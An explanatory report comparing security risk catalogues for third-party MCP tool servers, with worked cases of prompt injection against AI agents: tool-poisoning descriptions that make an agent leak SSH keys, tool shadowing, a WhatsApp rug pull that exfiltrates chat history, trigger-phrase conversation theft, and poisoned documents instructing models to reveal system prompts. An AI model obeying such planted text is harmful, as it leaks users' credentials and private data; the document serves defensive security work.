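# Security risk catalogues for third-party tool servers used by AI agents

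## What is a third-party tool server, and what does a risk catalogue record?

An AI agent is a language model that an application allows to take actions, such as opening files, querying a database or sending a message. It acts through tools, which are functions that the application runs when the model calls them. A tool server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to an AI application. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a new connector for every pairing of application and service. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The directory of servers for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has more than 950 entries, according to Anthropic's *Bringing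 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

Anyone can write a tool server, and many organisations connect their agents to servers that outsiders wrote or run. Several bodies have published risk catalogues for such servers. A risk catalogue names and defines risks, and usually gives countermeasures. The publishers include OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security; the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group; and the US National Security Agency (NSA). OWASP's catalogue, the MCP Top 10, was still a beta in late November 2026. To understand the entries in these catalogues, readers need some idea of what passes between an agent and a server.

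### One request from start to finish

The host is the AI application that contains the model, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The client is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server, so a host with four connections runs four clients. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses a weather tool as its worked example. A question about the weather in San Francisco would go as follows:

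1. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`, and the server replies with an entry for each tool. The entry for `weather_current` contains that name, a description ("Get current weather information for any location worldwide") and a parameter schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes. Here they are a location, which is compulsory, and a choice of units, which is optional.
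2. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and puts it before the model, along with the user's question.
3. The model picks `weather_current` and fills in the arguments: San Francisco, imperial units.
4. The host intercepts this output and finds the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The server does the work. A weather server would normally query an outside weather service, using a password or key if the service demands one.
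6. The server returns text (68°F, partly cloudy) and the host adds it to the conversation. The model reads it, then answers the user or calls another tool.

One sentence from a user can set off many such rounds, and the user may see only the final result. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a travel assistant that, from a prompt of a few words, works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary.

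The protocol governs only the messages between client and server. The client sends arguments and receives text, but it cannot tell from this exchange whether the server queried a weather service, kept a copy of the arguments or made up the temperature. The server may also add, remove or reword tools later. It can notify subscribed clients of these changes, but delivery is not guaranteed, so a well-designed client also refetches the list periodically.

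### The model reads the server's own words

Most risks specific to tool servers arise because the model decides what to do by reading text from the server. With an ordinary software library, a programmer reads the documentation, judges it and writes a fixed call. An agent reads the documentation while it is running and acts on it immediately, often without a person reading it too.

The server supplies the tool names, the descriptions, the notes inside the parameter schemas and the results. It also supplies the error messages, which clients should pass to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) encourages server developers to use this text to inform the model. For instance, a server that creates shopping baskets should state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts, so that the model has this information before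 it creates one. This works only because the text influences what models do. A host therefore cannot just strip it out, since the model would have little left on which to base its choice of tool.

Suppose the weather tool's description also included an instruction to open the user's file of saved passwords before each call and append its contents to the location. A programmer who found this in a library's documentation would delete the library, but a model might follow the instruction if another tool gave it access to files. The model would then send the passwords to the server in the arguments of an ordinary weather query.

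This is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), attributes the problem to language models receiving trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream, with no built-in mechanism for telling them apart. Developers train models to refuse suspicious instructions, and they add classifiers that look for attacks, but the coalition warns that such measures are "not ironclad".

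Hostile text can also come from someone other than the server's author. In work cited by the Coalition for Secure AI, researchers showed that text in a customer's support ticket could make an AI coding tool expose private database tables. The tool reached the database through an MCP server for Supabase, a database service. Nobody had tampered with the server, and it fetched the ticket as it was supposed to. Reviewing a server's code and descriptions would catch the doctored weather tool but not this attack, because the hostile text was in the ticket.

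### Where the server runs

A local server runs as a process on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the client starts the server and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the streams that operating systems give every program. The process typically has the same privileges as the user, so a third-party server can directly read any file the user can open, regardless of what the model does.

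A remote server runs on another machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP, the web's protocol. The server cannot directly access the user's disk, but whatever the model puts in a tool call's arguments goes to the operator's machines. The operator can also change the server's code at any time without the user installing anything.

The Coalition for Secure AI sorts deployments into three patterns. In the all-local pattern, client and server share a machine, and security depends entirely on the state of that machine. The coalition considers this pattern suitable for development and personal use but doubts that it gives enough isolation for production systems with sensitive data. It recommends running the all-local pattern with a sandbox, an environment that limits what the program can access.

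In the single-tenant pattern, the client connects over HTTP to a hosted server that serves one customer. The client and server must authenticate each other's traffic and encrypt it, and the client must store its credentials securely. For companies, the coalition adds an allowlist of the only servers the client may connect to.

In the multi-tenant pattern, a service provider runs one server for many customers, so security depends on the provider keeping their data separate. That separation has failed at least once. In May 2025, a flaw in the server of Asana, a maker of project-management software, let data cross between organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises.

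These patterns describe where servers run and whether they are shared. They don't specify who wrote the code or what the server can reach, which the coalition treats as separate factors. Even if every server runs locally, all of the code may have been written by third parties.

### Whose server it is

Writers often conflate four terms for tool servers. A third-party server is written or operated by someone other than the organisation that uses it. An unofficial server gives access to a service, such as GitHub, but was not published by that service's provider. An unvetted server is one whose code, publisher and behaviour the organisation using it has not reviewed. A shadow server, whoever wrote it, runs or connects to the organisation's agents without the organisation's approval or oversight.

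These labels overlap but are not interchangeable. GitHub's own server is official, but it is still third-party for everyone except GitHub. A script that an employee wrote and connected to the company's agent without telling the security team is a shadow server, even though no outsider was involved. A volunteer's server for GitHub is no longer unvetted once the security team has read every line, but it remains unofficial. Each label calls for a different response. An unvetted server needs a review, while a shadow server has to be found before anyone can review it.

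### What the current specification requires

The current version of the protocol is dated 2026-07-28, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced a plan for two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*. The July revision removed the opening handshake between client and server and the protocol-level sessions that followed, so every request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The CoSAI paper analysed the versions of June and November 2025, and the NSA's document dates from May 2026, so any warnings in them about hijacked protocol sessions concern the older design. These warnings still apply where older servers run, because clients and servers may support several versions at once.

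Authorisation, the check on whether a caller may use a server, remains optional. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends a procedure for servers that support it over HTTP. The procedure builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The server refuses the client's first request and directs the client to an authorisation server. The user approves the access in a browser, and the client obtains a token, a temporary pass that it attaches to every request. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. Local servers that use the standard streams instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings available to the process on the machine.

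Because the whole mechanism is optional, a server that lets anyone in can still conform to the protocol. The NSA reports that many implementations have no authentication. The mechanism protects a server and its data from unauthorized callers. Even if every server adopted it, clients would have no assurance that a server is honest, because a malicious operator can also implement OAuth correctly.

The specification's one firm rule on honesty is that clients must treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Annotations are optional labels that a server uses to describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or may destroy some. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March describes all annotations as hints that are not guaranteed to be accurate. The Coalition for Secure AI quotes a broader principle from the specification, which treats all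 "descriptions of tool behavior" as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

This principle offers a fair amount of protection with annotations, because a client can ignore a "read-only" label and ask the user for confirmation anyway. Its effect on descriptions is less clear, because the client still passes them to the model, which has to read them to choose a tool. The page on tools also does not specify how a server comes to be trusted. The NSA quotes the protocol's own documentation as stating that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." Someone in the organisation that uses the servers has to decide which ones to trust and with what, and risk catalogues exist to inform that decision.

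### The vocabulary of risk

Catalogues use a few security terms that people treat as near-synonyms in everyday language. The weather server described earlier might look up the forecast by pasting the location into a command line, which the operating system executes. If the "location" is a city name followed by a second command, the machine runs that command as well as the forecast lookup.

The weakness is the type of mistake, in this case putting unchecked input into a command. The vulnerability is that mistake in the affected versions of this server. The threat is anyone or anything that could exploit it, such as an attacker who plants a web page telling visiting agents to check the weather in a place whose "name" contains a command. The risk combines the likelihood of exploitation with the harm it would do, so the same vulnerability poses a small risk on an empty test machine and a large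 one on an administrator's laptop. A control reduces that likelihood or harm. For example, the developer could reject anything that does not look like a place name, or the user could run the server in a sandbox.

Five abbreviations for older and more general reference systems turn up throughout the catalogues:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability in a particular product its own number. CVE-2025-49596, for example, is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run code remotely until version 0.14.1 fixed it.
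- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a list of types of weakness; the weather server's mistake is CWE-78.
- CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) is a list of methods of attack.
- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is a method of scoring the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10.
- STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

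A risk catalogue for tool servers is more general than CVE. Each entry describes a type of problem that could affect many servers, and usually includes a name, a definition, consequences, examples and countermeasures. The weather server's flaw belongs under MCP-T3, the Coalition for Secure AI's entry on failures to validate input. The definition includes a cause specific to AI: developers assume that input is safe once it has passed through a language model, but the model may reword a malicious command without making it harmless. The listed consequences include command injection, the attack in the example. The controls listed are cleaning the data, guardrails (automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of the model) and sandboxing.

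Catalogues use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The Coalition for Secure AI lists nearly forty "threats", including command injection, which is a method of attack; excessive permissions, a weakness; and lack of observability, a missing control. A single incident could involve all three. The number of entries in a catalogue is therefore a poor measure of how many risks it covers, and two catalogues can describe the same problem under completely different names.

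## Which catalogues cover tool servers, and how was each made?

General frameworks for AI risk existed before any list for tool servers. The Coalition for Secure AI names several, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The Coalition wrote a separate list for tool servers because the older frameworks rely on the parts of a system behaving predictably, and a language model acting on a server's text does not.

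At least five publishers, including OWASP, the coalition and the NSA, now have lists specific to MCP. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit for cloud security, has two. Seifried (2025) announced both in *Securing the Agentic AI Control Plane*. Researchers at Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, included one in a much larger framework. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) describe that framework in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*.

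| Publisher | Date | Status | Intended readers | Structure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Labelled 2025 | Beta, phase 3 of 5 | AI developers, machine-learning engineers, security practitioners | 10 categories, MCP01 to MCP10 | Public drafting and community review |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 8 January 2026 | Board-approved, but marked draft | Security staff and developers who build servers or connect to them | 12 categories, MCP-T1 to MCP-T12, over 34 numbered threats | Industry working group, documented incidents |
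| NSA | May 2026 | Version 1.0 | Defence and national-security organisations, and other adopters | 8 concerns and 9 recommendations, without identifiers | Published research, protocol documents, incidents |
| Cloud Security Alliance (Seifried) | August 2025 | Open resources, still growing at launch | Organisations adopting MCP | 10 server risks and 10 client risks | No method in the announcement |
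| Cisco (Chang and colleagues) | December 2025 | First release | Developers, security teams, governance staff | 14 threat types in 4 groups | Cisco's research and attack testing |

All of these dates fall before the protocol's revision of 28 July 2026. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moved responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to developers and the endpoints they run. If Kale is right, a catalogue's categories may still apply even though different people are now responsible for some of its countermeasures. The protocol's new deprecation policy keeps the July changes in place until at least mid-2027, so publishers can update their catalogues for a fairly stable design.

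### The OWASP MCP Top 10

OWASP's lists of web application risks are a standard reference among security teams, and even the NSA's sheet cites one. A new top ten from OWASP therefore attracts attention well before it is finished. The OWASP project page gives these ten titles:

- MCP01:2025, Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure: passwords, keys and tokens left in code, logs or the model's memory.
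- MCP02:2025, Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep: permissions that grow over time until an agent can do far more than it should.
- MCP03:2025, Tool Poisoning: tampering with tools or their outputs to manipulate the model.
- MCP04:2025, Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering: compromised components in the software on which a server or agent depends.
- MCP05:2025, Command Injection & Execution: untrusted input that ends up in a system command or other code.
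- MCP06:2025, Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads: hostile text that the model follows as an instruction.
- MCP07:2025, Insufficient Authentication & Authorization: weak or missing checks on who is calling and what they may do.
- MCP08:2025, Lack of Audit and Telemetry: too few records to investigate an incident.
- MCP09:2025, Shadow MCP Servers: servers that run without the organisation's approval or supervision.
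- MCP10:2025, Context Injection & Over-Sharing: sensitive information from one task, user or agent that reaches another.

The project says its list is based on "real-world threats, research findings, and industry feedback". The project page does not link any category to a dataset or a count of incidents, so the choice of risks reflects the contributors' judgement. The introduction mentions "model misbinding" and "covert channel abuse", which match none of the ten category titles, so it was probably written for an earlier draft.

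The project's road map has five phases. In phase 1, the team drafts the list, and in phase 2 it publishes the draft in a public repository and collects comments. Phase 3 is a beta release with pilot testing, during which the team asks users whether the list is usable and covers the right topics. Phase 4 is the final release, which incorporates lessons from the pilots, and phase 5 consists of periodic updates. In late November 2026, the road map still had "We are here right now" beside phase 3, although the list's identifiers carry the year 2025.

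Feedback on coverage in Phase 3 could lead the team to add, merge, rename or renumber categories, which would affect anyone citing the list. For example, if a contract requires suppliers to "address MCP09", currently shadow servers, and the final release moves shadow servers to another number, the clause will refer to a different risk. A safer citation gives the full identifier with its year, the title, the word "beta" and the date the writer consulted the page.

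Companies are already measuring their products against the beta. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a mapping last updated in April 2026, rates the company's agent-governance toolkit as fully covering seven of the ten risks and partly covering the other three. Microsoft describes the mapping as an internal self-assessment based on version 0.1 of the list and says it will update the mapping when the final version is released.

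OWASP's page gives two different licences for the list. The abbreviation, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, refers to a licence that forbids commercial use, but the spelled-out name, "Attribution-ShareAlike", refers to one that allows it. A company that wants to reproduce the list in a product should ask OWASP which one applies.

### Two names for MCP06

Microsoft calls the sixth category "Intent Flow Subversion" in its mapping and in *MCP06*, a page in its guide to applying the list on Azure, the company's cloud service. OWASP calls it "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads" in both the road map and the table of definitions on its project page.

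The web address of Microsoft's guide page still contains the words "prompt injection", which suggests that Microsoft changed the title from the older name. OWASP's contributors may have renamed the category in a draft without updating the project page, but that page records no such change. As of late November 2026, the title on the publisher's page was "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads", so it is the one to cite. Anyone looking for guidance can also search for the category's number, which both names share.

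OWASP's title describes the means of attack, while Microsoft's describes the result, in which the agent stops pursuing the user's goal. OWASP's definition compares the model to an interpreter that executes any text it receives. Microsoft's guide concentrates on instructions that arrive during a task, inside retrieved documents, tool schemas or tool outputs, and contrasts these with "classic prompt injection at the user boundary". A supplier that reports protection against "intent flow subversion" may have tested only retrieved content, so a buyer should ask what the tests covered.

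### How OWASP divides the ground between three lists

OWASP has two other top-ten lists for AI, one for applications built on large language models (LLMs) and one for agentic applications. Both come from its GenAI Security Project, which released the agentic list in December 2025 (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025).

Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, a guide from a security vendor, divides the three OWASP lists by layer. The LLM list covers risks to the model itself, such as prompt injection and poisoned training data. The agentic list covers what can go wrong when a system acts autonomously. The MCP list is the narrowest and covers the layer between an agent and outside systems, where the agent discovers tools, passes context to them and calls them.

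An AI travel agent that uses the weather server from the previous section could face risks from all three lists. The LLM list covers attackers planting false examples in the model's training data. The agentic list covers problems with the agent's autonomous behaviour, such as rebooking a whole holiday because of one rainy afternoon. The MCP list covers tool poisoning (MCP03), such as the server's operator hiding an instruction in the tool's description.

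The lists overlap. Cycode gives prompt injection as an example of a model-level risk, but it is also MCP06 in the MCP list. This is hard to avoid, because the weakness is in the model while the hostile text often arrives through a server. An organisation that adds up its findings from all three lists will therefore count some problems twice. If it uses only the MCP list, it will have no category for poisoned training data. The MCP list is still the closest fit of the three for deciding whether to connect a particular third-party server.

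On 2 September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of one of the three, the LLM list, together with an Agent Control Standard for securing agentic systems. Tables that match MCP risks to entries in the LLM list may therefore refer to the previous edition, and readers should check the year before relying on the entry numbers.

OWASP also has an MCP Governance and Risk Project, but its page had no list of risks in August 2026, although the project's name suggests a companion catalogue. The page had little beyond a software licence and the name of the project's leader, Vandana Verma Sehgal, who also leads the MCP Top 10.

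### The Coalition for Secure AI's twelve categories

The coalition is a project of OASIS Open, a standards body, and its members are mostly technology companies. The paper's three editors work at NVIDIA, Anthropic and Google, and the contributors include staff from Cisco, Amazon, IBM, Red Hat, Dell and PayPal. The coalition also worked with the protocol's maintainers so that developers could apply its recommendations.

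Anthropic thus contributed to a catalogue of its own protocol's weaknesses. Its involvement gave the writers access to people who know the design well, and the text shows little sign that it softened their criticism. The entry on trust boundaries, for example, attributes the problem to a "fundamental architectural flaw" in the protocol, which assumes too much trust between clients, servers and outside services.

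The paper covers the protocol, its implementations, the supply chain of servers and tools, and the management of identity and access. It leaves out misinformation, AI ethics, legal compliance, and general model safety except where it affects security. It mainly addresses people who secure, build or connect to servers. In the longer term, it also addresses the protocol's maintainers, for whom it recommends changes to MCP.

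The coalition's governing board approved the paper on 8 January 2026, but a heading inside it reads "Status: Draft". The board evidently cleared the text for publication without declaring it finished. A careful citation should include the version code on the title page.

The twelve categories run roughly through the layers of a system:

- MCP-T1 and MCP-T2 deal with identity and access control.
- MCP-T3 and MCP-T4 deal with input, first where software fails to check it and then where a model fails to separate data from instructions.
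- MCP-T5 and MCP-T6 deal with the confidentiality and integrity of data and code.
- MCP-T7 and MCP-T8 deal with sessions, transport and network isolation.
- MCP-T9 to MCP-T12 deal with misplaced trust, limits on resources, the supply chain and logging, in that order.

For each category, an appendix describes the technical failure and its effect on the wider system, and gives example vulnerabilities. A table in the main text lists the controls that apply. This detail makes the paper easier to work from than a list of titles, but much longer.

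The coalition sorts the individual threats within its categories into three tiers. Seven threats, including tool poisoning, are specific to MCP because they arise from its architecture. Eight, such as prompt injection, are familiar threats that take a different form or grow worse in MCP systems. The remaining 19, more than half of the total, are conventional threats that an experienced security team already knows, such as command injection and stolen credentials.

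The three tiers add up to 34 threats, although the total in the abstract is "almost forty". The table has 44 entries because nine threats appear under more than one category, including shadow servers, which appear under three (MCP-T6, MCP-T8 and MCP-T11). This repetition is reasonable, since an unapproved server can be a failure of verification, network isolation and record-keeping at once.

Other irregularities look like leftovers from editing. The table lists threat 8 as "Confused Deputy", a threat that MCP changes, under MCP-T1 and as "Privilege Escalation", a conventional threat, under MCP-T2. (A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone not entitled to it.) One definition gives prompt injection's number as 12, but it is 11. MCP-T4 has different titles in the table and the appendix. None of this affects the substance, but a spreadsheet that tracks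 threats by number alone will mix some of them up. Recording each threat's category and name as well avoids this.

### The NSA's concerns and recommendations

The NSA's document is an information sheet from its Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The agency develops such guidance for national security systems, the Department of War and the defence industry, and allows wider distribution. In its press release of 20 May, the NSA (2026) says the advice is for organisations that adopt MCP "in high-stakes or production environments". This catalogue looks the most finished of the five because it is version 1.0 and has no draft or beta label.

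It is also the hardest to use as a checklist. The NSA sets out eight concerns under plain headings, without numbers or codes:

- access control
- insecure serialisation, which means unsafe ways of packing structured data for transmission and unpacking it again
- poor approval workflows
- token and session security
- misconfiguration and poor implementation
- inconsistent behaviour between implementations
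- poor or missing audit logs
- denial of service, including attacks that exhaust a server with overly complex tasks

The sheet later lists nine recommendations for organisations. Four are to choose MCP projects that are still maintained, separate components into zones of trust, validate parameters, and sandbox tools. The other five are to sign messages, filter tool output before passing it on, log every call, track and patch vulnerabilities, and scan networks for open or unauthorised servers.

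The NSA does not pair the concerns with the recommendations, so a team that wants a table of risks and controls has to build it. Some are easy to match, such as missing logs and the advice to log every call. But no recommendation addresses inconsistent behaviour by name, and no concern is specifically about unauthorised servers, though the NSA recommends scanning for them.

The eight headings also omit prompt injection and tool poisoning, two of the best-known problems with third-party servers, although the passage on serialisation mentions embedded prompts. Both appear in a separate part of the sheet that gives six examples of real-world security issues. In one, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also used a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated the client into exposing the user's messages. The examples are therefore part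 of the catalogue in practice, even though the NSA does not count them among its concerns.

The NSA's sheet has 25 references. Eight are to the MCP project's own pages, and most of the others are to security companies and academic papers. One is to the Coalition for Secure AI's paper, whose concerns the NSA calls "closely related" to its own. Agreement between the two catalogues is still some evidence for a claim, since the NSA's staff presumably would not repeat one they thought wrong, but it is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would have provided.

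### The Cloud Security Alliance's two lists

The alliance has separate lists of ten risks for servers and ten for clients. This suits organisations that use third-party servers, because they usually control only the client. They can act on the client list themselves and use the server list to decide what to ask the operator.

Seifried announced the lists in August 2025 as part of a resource centre that also offered programs for finding and auditing servers, and public databases of audit results and vulnerabilities. Version 0.1 of a security baseline was "coming soon" at the time. The alliance mapped its material to its existing control frameworks, including the Cloud Controls Matrix and AI Controls Matrix, so a company already audited under one of them can add MCP risks to its existing paperwork.

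The alliance does not explain in the announcement how it selected its twenty risks. It is relaxed about employees without technical training building and connecting servers. Seifried expects this to happen, compares it to the spread of spreadsheets, and wants each organisation to decide how much of it to allow.

### Cisco's fourteen threat types

Chang and colleagues sort their 14 MCP threat types by what the attack does. Three types mislead the model into harmful or unintended tool calls. Three replace or corrupt the tools themselves. Four give attackers access to files, internal services or secrets, and four run hidden or unauthorised code.

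Each type comes with a severity level, warning signs, countermeasures and a link to Cisco's wider framework. That framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, numbered to show how they nest. For example, AISubtech-3.1.2 is the second subtechnique of the first technique under the third objective, impersonation. It covers an attacker who registers a malicious tool with the same name as a legitimate database tool but a higher priority, so agents call it instead. The numbering lets a testing team record exactly which subtechnique it tried.

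Cisco's framework has a separate list of 22 supply-chain threats, including malicious packages, compromised registries and packages whose names imitate trusted ones. Cisco wrote it mainly with AI model files in mind, but a third-party server can reach an organisation by the same routes, so anyone assessing one with the framework needs this list as well as the MCP list.

Cisco's researchers drew on their own attack testing and a review of existing frameworks. Their report includes a table that compares the coverage of their framework with that of the existing ones on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework receives a "Yes" on all seven, and no other framework receives more than one. Cisco chose these dimensions as the basis for its framework, so this result was almost inevitable. The comparison also provides no information about the MCP Top 10, because the only OWASP lists named in the report's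 abstract are those for LLMs and agentic applications.

### A longer catalogue of techniques

Another catalogue, SAFE-MCP, is much more fine-grained. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) describes it as a catalogue of more than 80 techniques for attacking language models that use tools. Frederick Kautz, a contributor to the foundation's working group on AI security, introduced it. It is modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of methods for attacking ordinary computer systems.

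A list of techniques serves a different purpose from a top ten. A tester can try each technique against a server, and a monitoring team can check whether its alarms would detect it. A manager choosing the first few controls to pay for needs a shorter list than eighty entries, but a category such as "Tool Poisoning" is too broad to help a tester decide what to type.

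## Which risks come from text that a server gives the model?

Attackers can plant instructions in a tool's definition, which the model reads before it chooses a tool, or in the tool's results, which the model reads after a call. The catalogues name these attacks by where the text appears and who put it there, but nearly all of the attacks exploit the same weakness in language models.

### One stream for instructions and data

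Models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, which is the weakness behind prompt injection. The Coalition for Secure AI gives this weakness its own category, MCP-T4. Tool descriptions and results enter the same sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) as the developer's instructions, so anyone who can add text to that sequence may be able to change what the agent does next. For example, an agent can start a data leak just by reading an email that contains malicious instructions.

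OWASP's *MCP06:2025*, the detailed page for that category of its beta list, likens prompt injection to SQL injection, in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and poorly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. Models have no counterpart to the parameterised query, so prompt injection can't be prevented in the same way.

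Hosts can at least label the parts of the model's input and order them carefully, though the best order is unclear. An OWASP checklist classifies a system as vulnerable if its safety rules come after retrieved content, but the countermeasures on the same page recommend putting the rules after that content or, preferably, keeping the two separate. The page is unfinished (its reference list contains only the placeholder "abc"), so the final release may resolve the contradiction.

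MCP-T4 describes a weakness in models, but engineers can still reduce its effect on the whole system by building a boundary outside the model. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) recommends a design called CaMeL, which uses two models. One reads untrusted data in quarantine, and the other has the privileges and decides what happens.

### Instructions hidden in a tool's definition

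The term "tool poisoning attack" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company, which develops security software for agents, used it for malicious instructions in a tool description that are visible to the model but not to the user.

Its researchers demonstrated the attack with a tool that took two numbers to add and a free-text note. The tool's description contained instructions to copy two files into the note and to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. The files were the settings for the user's other servers, which typically include credentials, and a private key for logging in to remote machines. Cursor, an AI code editor, followed the instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog box hid most of the arguments, so the user could not see that they included the key.

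The server's author or operator controls this text, as does anyone who takes over the server. The model reads it as soon as the host supplies the list of tools, even if the user never needs the tool. The text stays in the model's view for the rest of the conversation, so an attacker can delay the harm. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a poisoned tool description that makes the model forward the whole conversation when the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". The trigger could instead be text that looks like a password or a financial identifier. A brief test of such a server would probably not reveal the attack.

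Business software is open to the same attack. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance team builds an agent to help with invoices. The agent can reach the company's approved vendor list, its email and a third-party server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves that server without a separate security review, and a later update poisons the tool's description. No malicious code needs to run. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* explains that the agent treats the description as a legitimate instruction and sends out sensitive information in a normal-looking tool call.

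The Coalition for Secure AI defines tool poisoning as malicious modification of a tool's metadata, configuration or descriptors, which the client receives through the `tools/list` request. The definition presumably also covers servers that were malicious from the start, although "modification" read literally would exclude them. The coalition calls tool poisoning a recognised risk for clients that connect to unvetted servers, which supports the broader reading.

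The coalition has a separate entry for full schema poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the structure of the tool's definition. The attacker might add hidden parameters, change the type of result that the tool returns or set harmful default values. The tool still appears compatible with everything around it, so monitoring software may not detect the change, which affects every later call.

Schema poisoning can work without any sentence that looks like an instruction. For example, a file-sharing tool might have an optional "visibility" setting that defaults to "public". A model that leaves the setting alone will publish the user's documents, and a scanner that searches descriptions for suspicious commands will find none. The user sees a request to share a file, as they asked.

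In practice the two entries overlap. The adding tool's instructions were in its description, so the attack counts as tool poisoning, but it sent out the stolen files through a parameter in the schema that no adding tool needs. OWASP has no separate category for schemas, so tampering with either the description or the schema belongs under MCP03.

### One server's description, another server's tool

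The servers connected to a host cannot read one another's messages, but the model reads all their descriptions together, and a sentence in one description can refer to a tool from somewhere else. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. (Shadow servers, the unapproved ones, are a different matter.)

In the company's test, Cursor had access to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious one for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a false rule about the email tool, and Cursor then sent all the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user saw the trusted tool send an email as requested, and the wrong address appeared only in the call's arguments.

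A few days later the company published a more elaborate version, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The attack runs as follows:

1. The user connects an agent to a trusted server that can read and send WhatsApp messages. The user also connects the attacker's server, which offers a tool for random facts, and approves it after seeing a harmless description.
2. The next time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a different description. This is a rug pull, a harmful change after approval, and the client does not notify the user.
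3. The new description contains invented technical rules for WhatsApp. Under these rules, every outgoing message must go to a certain number and must include the user's earlier chats.
4. The user asks the agent to send somebody a greeting. The model applies the false rules when it fills in the arguments for the trusted server's sending tool.
5. The client asks the user to confirm. The dialog box shows an unfamiliar phone number and a message that seems to consist of "Hi". The chat history is in the same message but far to the right, outside the visible part of the box.
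6. The user confirms, and the trusted server delivers the history to the attacker through WhatsApp itself.

Nobody called the random-facts tool, and the attacker's server never contacted the WhatsApp server. The attacker's server only had to supply a description, so a sandbox around it would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption did not help either, because the agent could read the decrypted messages, just as the user could. However, the model could send only chats that the agent had already loaded into the conversation.

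The NSA includes this case among its examples and says the exposure happened "without user notice or approval". This is slightly inaccurate, because the user did approve a call to the sending tool, but the dialog box misrepresented the call. An organisation that read only the NSA's version might conclude that a confirmation step would have stopped the attack.

Despite the attention this case received, the catalogues barely classify tool shadowing, the main technique behind it. The Coalition for Secure AI mentions it only as an example under MCP-T6, its category for missing integrity checks, without numbering or defining it. OWASP's list includes it under MCP03 with every other poisoned description. Tool shadowing changes what a reviewer has to consider, because a server with no access to anything sensitive can still do serious damage if it shares a host with a server that has such access.

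### Instructions planted in the data

The attacks described so far require a malicious or tampered server, but attackers can also put instructions in content that a legitimate server will fetch. The coalition calls this resource content poisoning and lists databases, documents and responses from online services as possible sources. Anyone who can write to such a source can plant instructions there. The model reads them only after a tool call returns them, and the user typically sees an ordinary request and answer. The instructions can affect every agent that retrieves them until someone finds and removes them.

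OWASP's nearest category is MCP06, Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads. It covers untrusted content with hidden instructions, whether in user input, uploaded files, retrieved documents, metadata or images that software converts to text. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker puts an instruction in the title metadata of a PDF white paper and uploads it to a public knowledge base. When an agent is later asked to summarise the latest documents, it follows the instruction and exports a database instead.

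Another scenario involves a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. The attacker writes a document that closely resembles a common question, so that the search returns it often. Hidden instructions in the document tell the model to reveal its system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. OWASP points out that the resulting actions look like the agent's legitimate operations, which makes the cause hard to find in the logs.

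Microsoft illustrates how MCP06 looks to a user with the example of a developer who asks an assistant how to replace the company's API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to services. The assistant retrieves a wiki page that contains the correct steps and a hidden extra one. The developer gets a useful answer, but the hidden step also gives the attacker the current keys.

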